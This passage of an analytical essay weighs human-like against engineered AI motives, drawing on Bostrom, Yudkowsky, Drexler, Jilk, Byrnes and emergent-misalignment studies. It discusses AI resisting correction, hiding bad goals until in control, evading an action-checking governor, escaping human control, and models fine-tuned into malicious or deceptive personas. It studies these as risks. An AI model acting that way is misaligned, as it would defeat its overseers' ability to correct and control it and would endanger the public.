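Yudkowsky also argues that human values are fragile, meaning that a future missing just one of them could lose nearly all its worth. He imagines a mind with almost everything we care about except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having helped a friend or made a discovery, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most damage, though he calls making such a list a fool's errand.

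This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to design motives. Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty such values and that engineers have an independent 99 percent chance of getting each one right. They would get all twenty right about 82 percent of the time. If their chance with each value were 95 percent, they would get all twenty right about 36 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky argues that most capable machines would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. He is answering the objection that any capable machine would avoid repetition, because getting stuck is a bad way to achieve a goal. He seems right, since a machine that mines gold has to look for new deposits but has no need for variety in music.

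A more promising reply is that a machine could notice what its makers had forgotten. If programmers left boredom off a list of final goals, a machine that simply followed the list would never add it, but one that treated the list as evidence of what its makers wanted could observe that people hate repetition and correct the mistake. Fragility is therefore a much stronger objection to explicit coding than to value learning. It still applies to value learning, though, because an error in the value criterion could spoil everything the machine learned.

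Yudkowsky's claim is also less certain than his examples suggest. He concedes that losing a value would not always be fatal, and he refers readers to about three quarters of his earlier blog posts for the full defense. His examples are most alarming if one mind controls everything. If power were divided, a machine that never got bored might spoil only its own share of the universe.

Fragility is also a reason to prefer a human-like system to an invented one. A faithful emulation would have sympathy, a capacity for boredom and perhaps consciousness without anybody having to specify them, though it would also have human vices.

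### Designers' biases and disagreements

Engineers who try to leave out human flaws may add some of their own. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, an article for military readers, quotes two scholars who argue that the norms and assumptions of everyone who helps design a technology end up in it. "One cannot remove the human ghost from the machine," he writes, and he expects irrationality and fallibility to come with it. For example, an engineer who grew up admiring obedience might treat all disobedience as a defect and build a machine that could never side with a protester.

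Zweibelson uses this mainly to argue that no safeguard would contain a superintelligence, because the human traces in it would always leave something to exploit. Elsewhere in the article he is less interested in bias. He thinks the familiar story of a programmer whose prejudices turn a machine against humanity does not describe a true singleton, whose reasons we probably could not follow. But a machine could reason in ways we can't follow and still keep its makers' prejudices. If Bostrom is right that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, a prejudice in the machine's final goals would survive any increase in its intelligence, and the machine would become better at acting on it.

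Copying a person would not avoid this problem, because somebody would have to choose whom to copy. An artificial design can at least include ways to correct its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should treat what its programmers tell it about friendliness as probably true but open to revision. The AI would allow for typing errors and for deeper mistakes in how the programmers formed their views.

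An AI can only correct a mistake if there is some standard by which it is a mistake, and people often disagree about the standard. Partiality, for example, includes both hostility toward outsiders, which looks like an obvious flaw, and loving your own children more than other people's. A perfectly impartial machine might see no reason why a father should rescue his own daughter first. Some people would call that moral progress, while others would say the machine had lost one of the best things about us. Anger is similar, since it can lead to murder and also to campaigns against injustice.

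Moral philosophers have not settled these questions either. Bostrom cites a survey in which 25.9 percent of professional philosophers favored theories based on duties, 23.6 percent theories based on consequences and 18.2 percent theories based on virtues. Since no view has a majority, he concludes that most philosophers must be wrong. He also mentions that burning cats was a popular entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. If Parisians of the time could have designed an ideal character and fixed it forever, they might well have made one that enjoyed watching cats burn.

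For this reason, Bostrom wants to leave some of the moral thinking to the AI. The main proposal he discusses is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would try to do what humanity would want if we were better informed, had thought harder and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where people's idealized wishes broadly agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to impose one. Bostrom imagines that a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both accept this, because each believes that people who understood more would come around to his own view.

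At least one of them would be disappointed. If they still disagreed after the idealizing, the AI would leave the matter alone, which would not help a girl whose father refused to let her go to school. Someone would also have to decide what counts as being better informed or a better person, and different answers might produce different wishes. The proposal makes it less likely that one group's prejudices will last forever, but the designers would still have to make moral choices at the start.

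### A good machine with a cruel owner

If success means that the machine does whatever its owner wants, engineers might also succeed completely and then hand a tyrant a perfectly obedient machine. *AI-enabled coups* (2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. One reader commented that if AIs took over a country on somebody's instructions and then handed him the power, alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) would appear to be working.

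Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom refuse to obey. A machine with human motives might refuse too, or ask for a share of the power. The machine Bostrom suggests ought to refuse, since it would be compassionate in its own right and not merely obedient. The objection is therefore much stronger against obedient machines than against compassionate ones.

Someone planning a coup would not ask for a compassionate machine, so good motives can protect the public only if the people who pay for the machines want those motives or the law requires them. A machine that could refuse its owner might also be harder to correct. If its idea of compassion was slightly wrong and its makers tried to change it, the machine might resist for the same reason it would resist a tyrant, because it expected the change to cause harm.

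The same reader argued that a coup would also make it much easier for an AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AIs to carry out the takeover and could not easily have people monitor them at the same time. This risk might deter a careful plotter, though perhaps not an overconfident one.

According to Bostrom, coherent extrapolated volition would weaken the motives for conflict, because whoever built the machine would have no more say over its goals than anyone else. Rivals would therefore gain less by capturing the project. But this would work only if they believed that its makers would install these goals and not their own.

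### Capable systems that are not agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the argument's assumption so far that there will be an agent whose goals someone has to get right. Writers on superintelligence usually picture it as a rational agent pursuing some utility function, and Drexler points out that this picture began as an idealized model of human decision makers. By this reasoning, even a paperclip maximizer is human-like in one respect, because it is a single individual with a single set of aims, however bizarre.

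Drexler's alternative is "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each perform particular tasks and some would develop new systems. People would supply concrete goals, and the systems would draw on detailed models of what people approve and disapprove of. According to *Reframing Superintelligence*, agents would be one kind of product among others, and progress would not depend on them. To develop a cancer drug, for example, one service might propose molecules, another might predict side effects and a third might plan the trials. Together they could do what a superintelligent chemist could do, but none of them would need to want to cure cancer or to stay switched on until it was cured.

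In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler argues that the way people develop AI does not favor animal-like motives by default. Organisms that fail in evolution leave nothing to later generations, whereas training adjusts a system continuously. Developers can also adopt another team's good idea at once, while bats cannot acquire wings from birds. He thinks the result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or role. Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote that its general model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected.

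*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) also argues that the idea of an agent has a human-centered bias. It distinguishes "agentic" systems, which are inspired by agency and often partly autonomous, from "agential" ones, which are fully autonomous and produce themselves. Assistants built on language models are agentic, and so far only living things are agential. A system can therefore look like an agent without having a life of its own to protect.

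Drexler may be right about what is possible, but people might build unified agents anyway. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which reviews his model, also considers pressures toward systems that act as agents and seek power. One obvious pressure is convenience, since an owner who wants to get rich would probably prefer one system that looks for profits on its own to fifty services he has to coordinate himself.

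*Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of the 2019 report, objects that if everyone had full access to the services, a terrorist could send a self-replicating probe to Jupiter disguised as a science project. So either most people's access would have to be restricted, or protective systems would have to cover everywhere such a probe could go. At some point those systems would have to make decisions on their own, and people would again have to worry about the systems' motives.

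A collection of services could also end up behaving like an agent. Bostrom observes that firms and states are made up of people but can act as agents for some purposes, and not always as their members would wish. He imagines a totalitarian state that everybody hates but nobody can safely rebel against alone. People who connected services carelessly might create something similar. Even so, Drexler's approach would reduce the number of systems that needed good motives, and a mistake in a side-effect predictor would usually matter much less than a mistake in a singleton's final goals.

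### How likely success would have to be

Suppose, though, that people had to choose between a human-like system and an artificial one, and that either might end up in control. The artificial system could be better if its design succeeded and much worse if it did not. Some invented numbers show how confident its makers would have to be. Say that a human-like system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An artificial one has a 5 percent chance if its design succeeds and a 90 percent chance if it fails. If *p* is the probability that the design succeeds, the total risk of the artificial route is:

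0.05p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.90 − 0.85p

This is below 0.15 only if *p* is greater than 0.75/0.85, or about 88 percent. For a first attempt at something so difficult, 80 percent confidence would be impressive, but the artificial route would then carry a 22 percent risk and the human-like system would be safer.

The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | How likely success must be |
|---|---|
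| As above | More than 88% |
| A successful design never causes a catastrophe | More than 83% |
| Testers catch half of the failed designs and use the human-like system instead | More than 79% |
| The human-like system has a 40% risk | More than 59% |

With these numbers, catching half of the failures helps more than perfecting the successful design. Tests that catch failures would be hard to devise, since a clever machine with bad goals might behave well until it was in control. The threshold depends heavily on how bad human nature is. If careful selection could reduce the risk of a human-like system to 5 percent, the artificial route could never be safer than the human-like one. If Bostrom's pessimism about people with vast power is justified, the artificial route could be worth taking even with modest odds of success.

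In an intermediate design, engineers might start with human drives and shape them into a better character. Companies already train the characters of the language models they release.

The 88 percent applies to the decision to put an artificial system in a position of power, not to the decision to work on one. Bostrom writes only that it might be better "to aim for" improved motives. Researchers could reasonably spend years on a design with a 10 percent chance of success, provided they could recognize a failed design and were willing not to switch it on.

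## The defence of human-like drives

Bostrom expects AI pieced together from parts of the brain to be less safe, on average, than AI that engineers design from scratch. David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, reply that neuromorphic AI, a term they use broadly enough to cover deep learning, is not inherently more dangerous than other kinds and might have some advantages. Its makers could use what we know about people to predict its behavior, and could give it drives that make it seek human company and care for others.

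### When it is reasonable to compare a machine with a person

People often mispredict what a machine will do by imagining themselves in its place. A chess program, for example, does not attack because it is angry. But Jilk and colleagues argue that the comparison is legitimate, and even crucial, if engineers built the machine by working out how the human mind operates. If it acquired fears the way people do, a psychologist who had treated frightened people might know where its makers should look for trouble, whereas nobody has comparable experience with an entirely new kind of mind.

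This argument works only for the features the makers copied, and they may copy as little as they can. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defines brain-like AI as AI that can do the same kinds of intelligent things as people, for the same underlying reasons. Such an AI could still lack many parts of the brain, since some highly intelligent people have no sense of smell and some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs. Engineers in a hurry might find they can leave out sympathy too. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to have "radically nonhuman motivations" unless somebody works to prevent it, which is close to what Bostrom says about partial copies. The argument from psychology is therefore a reason to copy the social parts of the mind along with the parts that produce intelligence.

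### Whether anyone could prove a general AI safe

Bostrom would like the makers of the first human-level AI to understand it well enough to prove how it will behave. Jilk and colleagues answer that nobody knows how to do this for any kind of general AI, so neuromorphic AI is no worse off. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes their reasons at length:

- Nobody has a complete physical model of the world, so nobody could work out everything that would follow from a machine's actions.
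- No general procedure can determine whether a machine will keep to a given set of rules.
- People might construct a proof by hand for one machine, but a general AI would probably be very complicated, and they would need a new proof for every version of its code.
- Where researchers have proved something about a machine's behavior, the proof tends to cover what the machine intends, while opaque parts handle perception and movement.

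The point about procedures comes from a formal argument in Jilk (2016), *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, which objects to "language of certainty" and cites Bostrom's use of "guarantee" and "ensure" as an example. Jilk imagines a machine that alternately perceives and acts, and a rulebook that classifies every possible history of perceptions and actions as good or bad. The rulebook forbids something, but it always leaves the machine at least one good action. A machine passes if, after any good history, it chooses an action that keeps the history good. Whether it passes depends on what its program computes. Rice's theorem of 1953 shows that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

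Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove something similar about agents in which a language model can write and run programs. Such an agent could run a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm then requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program. Firm limits on the agent's context and running time make the question answerable in principle, but it remains intractable, as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes more broadly that nobody can maximize both the generality of a system and the certainty that it is safe.

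However, these theorems are about procedures that have to work on any program, and engineers can choose which program to write. Jilk admits that his theorem leaves room for proofs about particular machines. For example, it is easy to prove that a machine that never does anything is safe. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says we would be "toast" if somebody handed us a superintelligent machine and told us to control it, but that fortunately we get to design it. Russell lists whole brain emulation among the methods that guarantee we won't understand the result.

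Yampolskiy replies that the people who care about safety probably won't be the ones who design the first general AI. About 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading AI conference might attend its safety workshop. He estimates that even if they were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have at most a 9 percent chance of building it first. Workshop attendance is a crude way to predict who will succeed, but his pessimism about design has proved fairly accurate, since companies now train their best systems instead of designing each part. Neuromorphic AI may therefore be no harder to verify than the actual alternatives.

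Engineers might get some assurance without understanding the whole machine. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a separate program that would check every action the machine proposed and replace any that broke the rules. Engineers would only have to verify the governor, and they could attach one to a neuromorphic AI as easily as to any other. But the governor would check actions, while people mostly care about consequences. A clever machine might find a series of permitted actions with a terrible result. It might also build a successor without a governor.

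### Drives that intelligence might need

According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. Jilk and colleagues dispute this. They argue that basic drives, such as curiosity and an interest in other people, shape what a mind learns. A baby who paid no attention to faces or voices would presumably have trouble learning to talk. If a machine learned in the same way, its makers might have to give it some interest in people to make it intelligent at all. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) goes further and argues that every general intelligence needs drives, including curiosity and self-preservation, to cope with a dangerous and changing world.

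Bostrom meant the thesis as a claim about what is possible, so none of this refutes it. An interest in people is also different from kindness, since a good con man is interested in people too. Still, engineers have more need to know what their methods tend to produce than what is possible. If sociability comes with intelligence, they can at least use it as a starting point.

Minai thinks self-preservation gives rise to more specific drives, including a drive to dominate others. If drives and intelligence are tightly connected, engineers who want to copy only the good parts of human nature may be unable to remove this drive without making the machine less capable. Byrnes avoids this problem because he thinks programmers could define a brain-like machine's rewards more or less however they liked. On this question he is closer to Bostrom than to Jilk.

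### Appetites that can be satisfied

Jilk and colleagues also suggest giving a machine rewards that satiate. A hungry person eats and then stops wanting food, whereas a paperclip maximizer never has enough paperclips. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Herd* (2016), Herd and Jilk thought that most safety research assumed a machine that maximizes some goal, although motivation in mammals works very differently.

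The AI developer Ben Goertzel makes a similar complaint about Bostrom in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He argues that Bostrom mistakes the dangers of reward-maximizing machines for dangers of AI in general, and often writes as if the worst outcomes were likely when he has shown only that they are possible. Goertzel prefers the view of the researchers Weinbaum and Veitas that intelligence is "open-ended". On this view, a mind organizes itself and grows beyond what it was through close contact with a changing environment, and its values presumably develop too. This may well be a better description of people, but it is less clear why it should make a machine safe, since a mind that kept outgrowing its old aims could also outgrow its concern for us.

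Satiation is a more specific proposal, and whether it helps depends on how it works. Suppose a machine's goal is to have 1,000 paperclips and no more, and it is 99.9 percent sure it has them. If it maximizes the chance that it has reached its target, it might take over a factory, or even a planet, to reduce the remaining 0.1 percent of doubt, because the limit on its reward does not limit its effort. Hunger is different, because people lose interest in food after a good meal and don't keep checking that they ate. A drive that faded in this way would remove the reason for the extra effort.

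But hunger returns, and people who expect it to return stock up on food. A machine with modest, recurring needs might want a supply that would last a billion years. Some human desires are also hardly ever satisfied. Many rich people, for example, keep trying to get richer. Engineers would have to decide which desires to copy and make some of them easier to satisfy than ours.

### A good upbringing

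Jilk and colleagues would also raise the machine among varied, friendly people who set it a good moral example. Minai has developed this idea further. Companies now train a model on enormous amounts of data and correct its behavior afterward, which he compares to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, except that this adult already has vast knowledge. He would rather teach values in stages from the start, each suited to what the machine can understand, much as people house-train a puppy before its choices become too complicated. He wants the machine to find violating its values mentally intolerable, but admits that even this could fail under stress or bad influence, as it does in people.

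Since an upbringing can't replace innate drives, Jilk wants both. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, he still thinks the most promising machine would be fully neuromorphic and grow up much like a human child, with people who care for it.

### Why Herd changed his mind

Herd, Jilk's co-author, no longer thinks this way of looking at the problem is adequate, even for a fairly human-like machine. Such a machine would probably lack human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer and Byrnes has been working on them largely alone. Even if it had them, people behave tolerably only within a particular social setting, and the machine would be outside it.

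People can also behave terribly in their usual setting. Herd does not think psychopathy or false beliefs alone can explain genocide and slavery. Psychopaths help to start such movements, but most of the other people who take part have normal social instincts. Many convince themselves that the victims started it or are not really human, which lets them keep a good opinion of themselves and avoid trouble with their neighbors. Others don't believe this but go along because their families would suffer if they stopped.

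Herd's earlier research project, which Kumar describes, was about two ways a machine might change as it learned. Its motives might change, or its concepts might change while its motives stayed the same. A machine that always wanted to help people could do great harm if its concept of a person narrowed, roughly as happens when people decide that their victims are not human.

### Copying the kind drives and leaving out the cruel ones

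Byrnes agrees that human social instincts "leave something to be desired" and proposes to edit them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that someone has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence and has built a powerful machine that lies and cheats whenever doing so benefits it. Other groups will do the same within a year or two, perhaps within months, and efforts to stop them have failed, so the programmers ask him what to do. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, but he wants to have the least bad answer ready.

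Byrnes would start with the reward function, the part of the program that determines what the machine finds rewarding. The human equivalent is our innate drives, such as the one that makes food pleasant when we are hungry. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains why he starts there. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem), which sends rewards to the learning subsystem. By adulthood, what a person has learned is far too complex for anyone to understand directly, but the innate drives may be simple enough to copy. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes calls a machine with such drives a "social-instinct AGI", in contrast to a "controlled AGI", whose makers try to set its aims more or less directly.

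Byrnes thinks four rewards explain much of human social life:

| | With friends and people we admire | With enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Their feelings in general | **Sympathy:** we enjoy their pleasure and dislike their suffering | **Schadenfreude:** we enjoy their suffering and dislike their pleasure |
| Their feelings about us | **Approval:** we enjoy their good opinion and dislike their contempt | **Provocation:** we enjoy upsetting them, so we pick fights |

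He would keep sympathy and approval and leave out schadenfreude and provocation, which on his theory are the same two drives with the sign reversed. If this is right, programmers would only have to make sure that the sign never changed, because cruelty would have no separate mechanism. But the theory is a sketch of how the brain might work, and neuroscientists would need to confirm it before anyone could rely on it.

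This is a good answer to much of what Bostrom says about evil. Bostrom suggested departing from the human norm in chosen ways, and Byrnes proposes specific departures. They differ mainly about where to begin, because Byrnes would modify an existing mechanism rather than invent a more artificial one. An engineer who starts from human drives can look at several thousand years of history to see what might go wrong.

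A lot of human evil comes from motives other than cruelty, so a machine built without cruelty could still be vain, conformist and partial. The students in the Swiss experiment who took money from their followers presumably wanted the money and did not care whether anyone suffered. People who go along with a genocide for their neighbors' approval want one of the rewards Byrnes would keep. Wanting approval also makes people seek status, which he would prefer a machine not to do. Sympathy for friends can make someone unfair to everybody else.

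Byrnes can't drop approval, because he thinks sympathy alone would be disastrous. A machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel bliss. Approval counteracts this in people by making them take pride in respecting other people's wishes and following social norms.

To install these rewards, programmers would need to find the machine's concepts of human emotions, get it to use them when it thought about people, and connect the resulting thoughts to reward. Byrnes leans toward letting the machine watch a lot of video and then searching its learned model for the right concepts. People would then talk to it and give it problems to solve. Programmers could choose whose approval it valued, which parents can't do with their teenagers. But he says nobody has a comprehensive model of human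 emotions, and he isn't sure whether a partial one would be enough.

### Who counts as a person

A machine with human-like sympathy might extend it to the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to us as most of us are to bacteria, or it could care so much about the welfare of teddy bears that it neglected real people. Byrnes thinks that people have innate detectors for things like faces, voices and soft touch, which reliably respond to family members but not to bacteria. Sympathy for things between these extremes varies from person to person and can change. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or making new friends.

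People also withhold sympathy when it would be unpleasant or inconvenient, so a machine with perfect detectors could still learn not to use them. Byrnes would make the machine sympathize only with humans and let animals benefit to the extent that humans want them to. He thinks people mostly want animals to be treated well when this requires no sacrifice. That gives animals little protection when treating them well does require a sacrifice, and a singleton might apply the policy for a very long time.

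### Whether decency needs a chance of getting caught

The most important question about a machine with no equals is whether good behavior depends on others being able to punish bad behavior. Byrnes went back and forth on this question for a long time and presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes considers himself more scrupulous than most people, but when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would have no such scene to picture. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and alter their brains to make them adore it even more. On this view, the desire for approval produces cooperation among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another, but it would not restrain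 a machine that nobody could catch. People also tend to behave erratically or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, which fits the Swiss experiment on power.

The optimist replies that pride doesn't need an audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes fears being caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind it, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he is right. So he mainly fears failing to be honest, more than he fears other people's displeasure. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. If human decency does need an occasional risk of exposure, engineers might find out why and build a machine that stays decent without it.

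Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if a mind develops in the right way. His observation about honesty is good evidence that people can have such motives, but much weaker evidence that the motives would last. He has always lived among people who could catch him, and Lee, as the optimist concedes, never had absolute power. Staged temptations could not show whether a machine's motives would last either, because no engineer could give the machine real control of the world as a trial.

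Byrnes sees a dilemma in using human corrections to try to keep a machine honest. If its makers keep telling it which actions are honest, new technology will eventually create situations in which their labels are wrong. If they stop, the machine will keep learning, and its concepts may change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He finds both unacceptable and has not found a solution. Human friends have a mild form of the same problem, but they can usually resolve it because neither is vastly more intelligent than the other.

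### When one desire crowds out the others

A machine could have real virtues and still lose them slowly. Suppose it wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow social norms. It could shift the norms a little each year, without breaking a rule at any step, until most people thought it normal to spend their lives in a drugged stupor. Byrnes worries that a desire for a particular outcome is more rigid and persistent than a virtue, which can shift as opinions change.

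He also gives the reply that a virtuous machine need not be shortsighted, since it could notice where the nudges were leading and disapprove of the whole pattern. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a singleton could plan. If very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, some strength in between ought to be useful.

Nobody knows how strong the machine's sympathy should be, as Byrnes admits. There may be no right strength, since sympathy could become overwhelming before it was strong enough to be useful. A strength that suits a machine of human intelligence might also be wrong once that machine became a thousand times more capable. It is somewhat reassuring that ordinary people care about pleasure and still would not force others into an experience machine, but they have never had total control and a thousand years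 in which they might change their minds.

### Seeming honest and being honest

The way a machine acquires a virtue might affect how long the virtue lasts. Byrnes describes a man called Bob who becomes proud of his knowledge of wine, either because his friends admire wine experts or because he loves wine and comes to admire other people who love it. A machine that learned honesty in the first way would be trying to please someone, and it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. Byrnes therefore prefers the second way, and would make the machine hate being confused and love understanding things. He hopes this would grow into pride in telling people the truth, as he thinks it did in him.

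He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that he may like the idea because the nerd resembles him. It would read everything, work out what people should do about superintelligence, and explain the options to them. This is his favorite plan, though he expects it to fail, perhaps because people would ignore the advice. He also considers a machine that would solve the problem by itself. He expects it would escape human control and become a global dictator, though he hopes a benevolent one. This machine would need a much more exact idea of goodness than an adviser would, because it could build whatever future it wanted.

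### How good a machine has to be

Minai thinks nobody should expect a general AI to behave perfectly. To be useful, it needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, and the same abilities would allow it to deceive and disobey. He therefore proposes "bounded alignment", which means that a machine's behavior is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect no more than this from well-behaved people and trained animals, and he thinks machines with more natural drives and a proper upbringing could meet the same standard.

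This is a sensible standard for the future he has in mind, in which millions or billions of different machines live among us. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day that affect other people, and 99.99 percent of them are acceptable, it will still make about 37 unacceptable ones a year. Among many machines and people, others could often prevent or repair the harm. If the same machine ran the world, nobody else could do either, and its decisions would be much bigger. A ruler acceptable to "almost everyone", say 99 percent of eight billion people, would still be unacceptable to 80 million, who would have nowhere else to go.

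## What language models show about the choice

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. Engineers trained them to predict human writing and only afterward tried to give them a character, rather than copying human drives or designing a better set of motives from scratch.

A language model's architecture is mostly artificial, though nerve cells loosely inspired it. Its learning is harder to classify. The model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and has no body, parents or hunger, so its training is nothing like a childhood, but people wrote most of what it learns from. Its motives, so far as it has any, seem to come both from this writing, which exposes it to an enormous range of characters, and from later training, which rewards it for answering like one of them, a helpful assistant.

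A language model therefore has a largely human frame of reference without being a copy of any person. Bostrom wanted a machine to combine such a frame with better motives, and the frame turned out to be the easier of the two to produce. A current model can explain why paralyzing people's faces into grins would not make them happy. But language models learn human concepts before anyone tries to make them care about human values, and Bostrom thought the reverse order was safest.

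Training text about AI can affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on general web text and varied the extra documents about AI systems, which made up only about 1 percent of the text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and gave it a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to it.

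| What the model read about AI | Bad choices on questions the extra documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever was on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The web, plus extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The web, plus extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same safety training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one that had read the ordinary web. Even the model with extra reading about bad AIs did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily correct a habit that is already distinct. The multiple-choice questions mainly measure what a model expects an AI assistant to do. In a system that works by prediction,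 though, that expectation may be a large part of what takes the place of motives.

### Whether they pick up human vices

A model could acquire human vices from the text it was trained on, even though nobody copied the parts of the brain behind them. The best evidence comes from research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further on a small set of examples, to write insecure code. It began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

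Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to help write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of the model on one kind of answer in one field, then asked each copy 44 questions meant to bring out misbehavior. The copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

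The team then analyzed the models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they turned it down in the fine-tuned copies, those became less misaligned. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned many characters from human writing, including some bad ones. Bad advice is what a bad character would give, so training on it strengthens that character, including its other habits.

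Two studies from 2026 support this account, with some complications. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a single mid-sized model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two readings was a pattern that existed before any harmful training. Blocking this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the model without that fine-tuning made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

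This is strong evidence that the pattern matters, but blocking it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the test did not isolate the spread from that behavior to broader misalignment. Another of Nadaf's results fits poorly with the idea that models respond to a speaker's bad intentions. In the original research, the effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course. But in Nadaf's model, the copies trained on the course material gave somewhat more misaligned answers than the others.

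Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for where the bad characters come from. They made four open models misaligned, with rates of 17 to 35 percent, and searched a million web pages for text that activated the features responsible. They found many fictional villains and stories of domination and control. But training the models on these pages mostly made them incoherent and did not reliably make them misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned up the pages and added a suitable question to each. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, training on those produced misaligned answers up to 10.8 percent of the time, with far less incoherence.

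Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning ties a character the model has already learned to its role as the assistant. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. In either case, a model can learn about villains without becoming one, much as people can.

The fine-tuned models only partly resemble people with vices, because the models' bad behavior tends to extend to everything, like a cartoon villain's. People are often dishonest in one part of life and decent in the rest. A mechanic who gives bad advice about brakes, for example, does not usually recommend crimes as well.

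Even this picture may be too simple, because the usual tests give a single score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately in eight open models, before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 harmful datasets. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Gemma-4-31B, one of the most resistant, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception, so one kind of misbehavior can increase much more than the others. The two newest models had the lowest averages, which would be encouraging, but the lowest may be due to the fine-tuning method, which adjusted only some parts of that model's unusual architecture.

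The percentages also depend on the grader, which is usually another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but strange material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and it gave misaligned answers about 5.9 percent of the time. Small effects in this research could therefore come from almost any unusual training. Rates of 20 or 30 percent are harder to dismiss, especially when rates in careful controls stay near zero.

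The main lesson for anyone who hopes to choose how an AI departs from human nature is that traits can be connected inside a model in ways its makers did not intend, so engineers who change one trait may change several others. These side effects can be good or bad. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model on little more than a hundred examples of good code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

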